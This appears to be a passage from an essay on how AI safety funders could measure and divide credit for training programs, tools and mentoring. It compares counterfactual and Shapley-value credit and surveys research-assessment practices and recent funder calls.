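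A funder needs little more than a list of names to form the comparison group. Much of the paperwork on applicants to the NIH program no longer exists, but Azoulay and colleagues could reconstruct the finalists' careers half a century later because the index cards on them had survived. The funder should pay finalists who agree to write research plans. Feldon and colleagues gave their participants $400 a year, and doing the same for four trainees and four finalists over two years would cost $6,400, about 3% of the project's budget. Everyone should write under the same rules about AI assistance, or the reviewers may end up comparing the software each person used.

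One project is enough to show whether the prediction about the tool failed, if the team publishes the number of outside users and surveys them about how much time they saved.

Four trainees and four finalists are far too few to test a difference of 8 percentage points. If 30% of the finalists and 38% of the trainees end up in alignment research, a funder would need about 560 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take 140 projects of this size, or seven years of results for a funder who supports 20 a year. Several funders could reach that number sooner if they asked the same questions on the same dates and pooled the answers.

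## Who should get the credit for people and tools, and in what form?

Funders who pool their results will find some of the same people on each other's lists. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy), gives several examples. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, calls Harvard's student AI safety club "probably fairly counterfactual" for him and thinks the same of a conversation at one of its retreats. He also says that an internship at Redwood through MATS was necessary for his job there. If he is right about all three, crediting the club, the retreat and the internship with one added researcher each would count him three times. Hobbhahn, who credits MATS with Apollo's existence, also describes his earlier personal grants as "super important".

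The grantmaker admits to some cherry-picking, so these careers don't show how common such chains are. Coefficient Giving has broader evidence from a 2023 survey, in which it asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers. One career can therefore count toward four programs. University groups came up in 25% of the answers, 80,000 Hours in 20% and MATS in 2%, and 60% of respondents listed something that the Coefficient Giving team was funding. The 60% may be too high, because Coefficient Giving found some respondents through organizations that do this kind of work, and respondents knew who was asking.

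Programs also select people who have attended other programs. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a research group that fellows can apply to join, whose mentors list earlier mentorship programs among the things they look for. This is a reasonable way to choose fellows, but it means that some of them already appear in another program's results.

### Two programs and one researcher

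Suppose a person attends a camp and then a mentorship program, and becomes an alignment researcher. The camp's counterfactual credit is the number of researchers the field would have with both programs minus the number it would have with the mentorship program alone. If the person needed both programs, each gets credit for one researcher, and the credits add up to two. If either program would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so each gets zero credit, even though the field would have one researcher fewer if neither program existed.

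The Shapley value avoids both results by averaging over the orders in which the programs could have joined. With two programs there are two orders, and the camp's credit is

½ × [v(camp) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(mentorship)],

where *v* is the expected number of researchers from each combination. If the person needed both programs, this is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. If either was enough, it is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. The last row of the table adds an invented case between the two extremes.

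| Case | Neither program | Camp only | Mentorship only | Both | Counterfactual credit (camp + mentorship) | Shapley credit (camp + mentorship) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Each helps somewhat | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |

In the last row, the two programs together raise the person's chance of becoming a researcher from 10% to 80%. The Shapley credits add up to this gain of 0.7, while the counterfactual credits add up to more.

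The calculation needs all four probabilities, but a survey of people who attended both programs can supply only the 80%. If a grant and an employer also contributed, there are 16 combinations, and we can estimate only one of the 16 probabilities from the careers of people who had all four. Somebody has to guess the other 15 before a computer can work out the shares, which it can do instantly.

### The case for Shapley values, and where it fails

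In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) argued that people who try to do good should maximize their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. Shapley values always add up to the total impact, give equal contributors equal shares and don't depend on who came first. Sempere thinks the last property will be the most controversial. If credit depended on order, a contributor could gain credit by waiting. For example, a mentorship program that admits only people who have already attended a camp could take the camp as given and claim all the credit for each researcher.

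He also argues that the choice of measure affects decisions. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1,000. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units of good, or each fund a separate project worth 10. Each has a counterfactual impact of 15 in the joint project, because it needs both of them, so they choose it if they maximize counterfactual impact. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each in the joint project and 10 each in the separate ones, so if they maximize Shapley value, they choose the separate projects and produce 20 units of good instead of 15.

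But suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 into the joint project and can't get it back. Alice can now complete it and add 15 units, or fund a separate project and add 10. Her Shapley values are still 7.5 and 10, so following them would lose 5 units. Treating Bob's payment as fixed solves the problem, but then Alice is the only contributor and her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact. If the two can talk before either pays, they can compare 15 with 20 and need no rule for dividing credit.

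In the table, the Shapley value gives each program credit for half a researcher, whether the person needed both programs or either was enough. The difference matters to a funder because closing the camp would lose a researcher in the first case and nothing in the second. A funder can't tell from the Shapley value which case applies.

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. The essay is more convincing about dividing credit for past work than about choosing the next grant, because that choice requires estimating what the grant would add.

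Shapley shares are still useful for judging track records and dividing prizes. Sempere's hiring example shows how much credit they give to training when jobs are scarce. Several equally qualified people want one job worth 100 units of impact. With one applicant, the employer and the applicant get 50 each. With three, the employer gets 75 and each applicant 8.3. For seven applicants Sempere gives 85.7 and 2.4, but these are the figures for six. The employer adds all 100 units unless it comes first in the order, so its share with *n* applicants is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 87.5% for seven and leaves 1.8 units for each applicant. A program that trains an eighth applicant for the same job therefore deserves very little credit, while whoever pays for a second job deserves a lot.

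The shares also depend on how people count the contributors. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity that sends vaccination reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. A training program could exploit this. Suppose a person needed both a camp and a mentorship program. If the mentorship program listed its mentors, its research managers and its office as separate necessary contributors, its total share would rise from one half to three quarters. But if either program alone would have been enough, listing them separately would cut the mentorship program's share to one quarter.

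A program doesn't have much reason to adopt Shapley credit if others don't. If four contributors were all necessary, a program that switches can claim only a quarter of the credit, so its reported cost per researcher quadruples while the other three programs' costs stay the same. A funder would have to require every program to use the same method.

### How research institutions record people and software

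Public research agencies have dealt with similar questions for decades. In the early 2000s the US National Science Foundation (NSF) grouped its strategic goals under People, Ideas and Tools. Tools meant shared facilities, instruments and databases more than small software packages. NSF staff collected examples of achievements under each heading, and an outside committee used them to judge whether the agency had made significant progress. The goals made training visible in NSF's reports to the government, but examples chosen by staff can't show whether the headings changed which projects got money. NSF replaced the headings in its 2006 plan. It made a more concrete change in 2013, when it began to let applicants list "products", including software and datasets, where they had previously listed publications.

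UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, uses a narrative CV called the Résumé for Research and Innovation, in which applicants describe the ideas, tools and methods they have contributed and how they have helped other people develop. Reviewers read it when deciding on grants, so it can influence individual awards, which NSF's goals could not. To find out whether it does, UKRI could have two panels score the same applicants, one using the narrative and the other a list of publications. One drawback is that a narrative favors applicants who write well about themselves or use a language model to write it.

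The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA, 2013) names "highly trained young scientists" among the outputs of research, along with data and software. It asks institutions and funders to consider all these outputs and to stop judging people by the impact factor of the journals they publish in. Utrecht University, a signatory, announced in 2021 that it would drop the impact factor from hiring and promotion. The announcement is evidence that the rule changed, but a committee that ignores impact factors may still give a tool builder no credit.

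A working group of the scholarly network FORCE11 published software citation principles in 2016. Under these principles, authors should cite software as they would a paper, naming its creators and the exact version. Employers and funders can then use the citations as evidence of use if authors comply, though the biobank study suggests that many won't.

The *Journal of Open Source Software*, founded in the same year, lets tool builders publish a short paper that users can cite and committees already count. Reviewers install the software and check its documentation and tests. This helps tool builders whose employers count only papers, but it doesn't require those employers to value software for its own sake. The journal long used three months of one person's work as a rough minimum for a submission, but effort is a weaker test now that AI can do much of the programming.

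### What alignment funders look for in 2026

Alignment funders have published less formal rules. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invites proposals for fellowships, courses, bootcamps and other training. Past grants went to MATS, BlueDot's online courses and ML4Good's bootcamps. The team behind the call gave away over $150 million in 2025. It mainly wants to get more people working on these risks and to support those who already do, but it doesn't explain in the call how it scores proposals.

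It also says that the program isn't primarily for research itself. The organization, then called Open Philanthropy, planned to spend roughly $40 million on technical safety research through a separate call in 2025. A short alignment project can fit both programs, since it produces a finding and trained people. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that the line is fuzzy and that many grants do both. But if each team counts only its own kind of output, both could reject a project whose combined outputs justify its cost.

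Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, is more explicit, listing among its criteria the applicant's track record and strategic judgment and the project's risks and cost-effectiveness. Cost-effectiveness includes burdens on other people, such as collaborators' time, so an evaluator could count a scarce mentor's hours. Coefficient Giving expected a training proposal to have a solid record of relevant work, a compelling case that it would reduce catastrophic risk, or both. It also gave examples of tools it might fund, including a database of AI incidents and a platform for monitoring what AI systems can do.

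A third call covered careers in many fields, mostly outside AI. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reports that the most common grantees were career advising and fellowship programs linked to effective altruism, which the team judged by the number of high-impact career transitions per unit of budget. This measure is close to cost per added researcher, if the evaluators exclude people who would have changed careers anyway. The team found that applicants varied widely in how they monitored outcomes, and is considering clearer standards. One of its grants pays the ODI Fellowship, which places economists in governments, to measure its long-term effects.

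EA Funds, which pools donations and distributes them as grants, announced on August 11 that it is closing the Long-Term Future Fund and replacing it with the Transformative AI Fund (EA Forum, *Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). The Long-Term Future Fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, an average of about $43,000 each. The new fund has a full-time team and is starting with about $1 million, enough for about 23 grants of that size.

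EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists researcher training and "infrastructure, such as field-building" among the work it supports, usually with $10,000 to $150,000, but doesn't mention software. The announcement argues that the field already has many ways to develop people and far fewer ways to start the organizations that would employ them, as in Sempere's hiring example. Meyer's request for $30,000 to maintain TransformerLens would have fit the fund's usual range, but the fund seeks early-stage projects, and upkeep of an existing library is hard to present as new.

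The new AI fund will have to build its own track record. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the LTFF's record mostly reflects the judgment of particular people, who are leaving. Giving What We Can likewise declines, in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, to rely on its evaluation of the LTFF when assessing the new fund. A funder could assess training programs the same way, by asking which mentors and staff from the successful cohorts will still be there for the next one.

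Up to three quarters of the old fund's remaining money will go to existing applicants and other projects, mainly through a platform called Lightcone Commons. When several funders there want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. This gives them less reason to wait for someone else to pay, but it doesn't settle how much credit the project's participants or earlier programs should get.

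### Paying for tools that people use

A funder could reserve part of each grant for maintenance. Ten percent of a $200,000 project is $20,000, which buys four months of work at Meyer's rate of $5,000 a month. If only one tool in ten gets users, most of this money will maintain software nobody uses. Pooling the reserves of ten such projects would give $200,000, enough to maintain the one successful tool for 40 months, but the funder then has to spend time identifying it. If the funder pays for activity, maintainers can publish needless updates, and if it pays based on downloads, they can run automated tests that download the tool repeatedly. Paying maintainers to fix problems reported by named users is harder to game, though their friends can still report problems.

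A retrospective prize pays for a tool after it has proved useful. Optimism, a cryptocurrency project, distributed $1 million to software projects this way in 2021. The funder doesn't have to predict which tools will succeed, but someone else has to bear the risk. If a researcher has a 10% chance of winning $60,000 two years after releasing a tool, the prize is worth $6,000 on average and provides no income in the meantime. Such prizes therefore favor people with savings or an employer, unless investors pay researchers in advance for a share of the prize.

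The prize also comes after the work it rewards, so it changes behavior only if other researchers expect more prizes. The funder should therefore announce several rounds in advance. Candidates can campaign for votes, and a project's founder can claim the whole prize for a tool that later maintainers kept working. Shapley shares are a reasonable guide to dividing the money between the founder and the maintainers, since the tool has already been built.

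Funders may have to decide on a follow-up grant before they can see the first grant's results. Coefficient Giving typically gives an AI governance organization one or two years of funding at first and considers renewal when it has more evidence. It also says that the consequences of a career change can take years to appear. A program with a one-year grant will come up for renewal before its graduates are two years into their careers, which gives it a reason to admit people who can quickly get a job or publish a paper. The funder could make part of the renewal depend on how an earlier cohort has done, but it would then react more slowly to a program that has improved or declined.

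### Publishing results for every participant

Programs could publish results for everyone they admitted, including people who dropped out or never answered a survey. Tracking all of them takes staff time, and participants may not want their careers on a public list. An independent evaluator could instead compare the programs' lists privately, count each person once, and publish only totals. If one program reports 80 researchers and another 60, and 30 people appear on both lists, the total is 110, not 140. *Improving Impact Infrastructure in the Talent Space* proposes standard indicators and suggests exploring an independent evaluation agency for programs that help people increase the impact of their careers. It cites a 2024 estimate that two funders, Open Philanthropy and EA Funds, provided 80% of the money in the talent field and an even higher share for such programs. The two could therefore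 make common reporting rules a condition of most grants.

Complete reports would stop a program from leaving out its failures, but it could still choose participants who make its numbers look good. Suppose one program raises the share of its participants who become researchers from 30% to 60%, and another of the same size raises it from 70% to 80%. The first adds three times as many researchers, but the second has the higher placement rate. A funder who rewards placement rates will push programs to admit the people who need them least. Recording what applicants would do without the program helps, but applicants will learn to understate their alternatives if admission or funding depends on the answer.

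### Credit for tool builders and mentors

Authorship is the easiest reward to give people who build tools. It also affects their careers, since the mentors from Coefficient Giving look for co-authors of relevant papers when they choose fellows. A team can include a tool's builder as an author when the paper depends on work the builder did specially for it, and cite the tool otherwise. The drawbacks are longer author lists and arguments over who belongs on them. Builders could also demand authorship in return for routine help, or split one library into several packages to collect more citations. A statement of what each author did makes such behavior easier to spot. Counting lines of code would make the problem worse, because AI can produce as many as a builder wants.

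Mentoring is harder to record. A mentor's CV could list the people they supervised and what those people later did on their own, which would give mentors a reason to spend time on someone else's project. Counting mentees would encourage mentors to take on more people than they can supervise. Counting mentees' later papers would favor mentors who pick applicants with the strongest records, the same problem as with placement rates. Mentees can report how much help they received, but many will need a reference from their mentor. The program could collect these reports in confidence a year later, after most mentees have found their next position, and show mentors only the combined answers from several cohorts.
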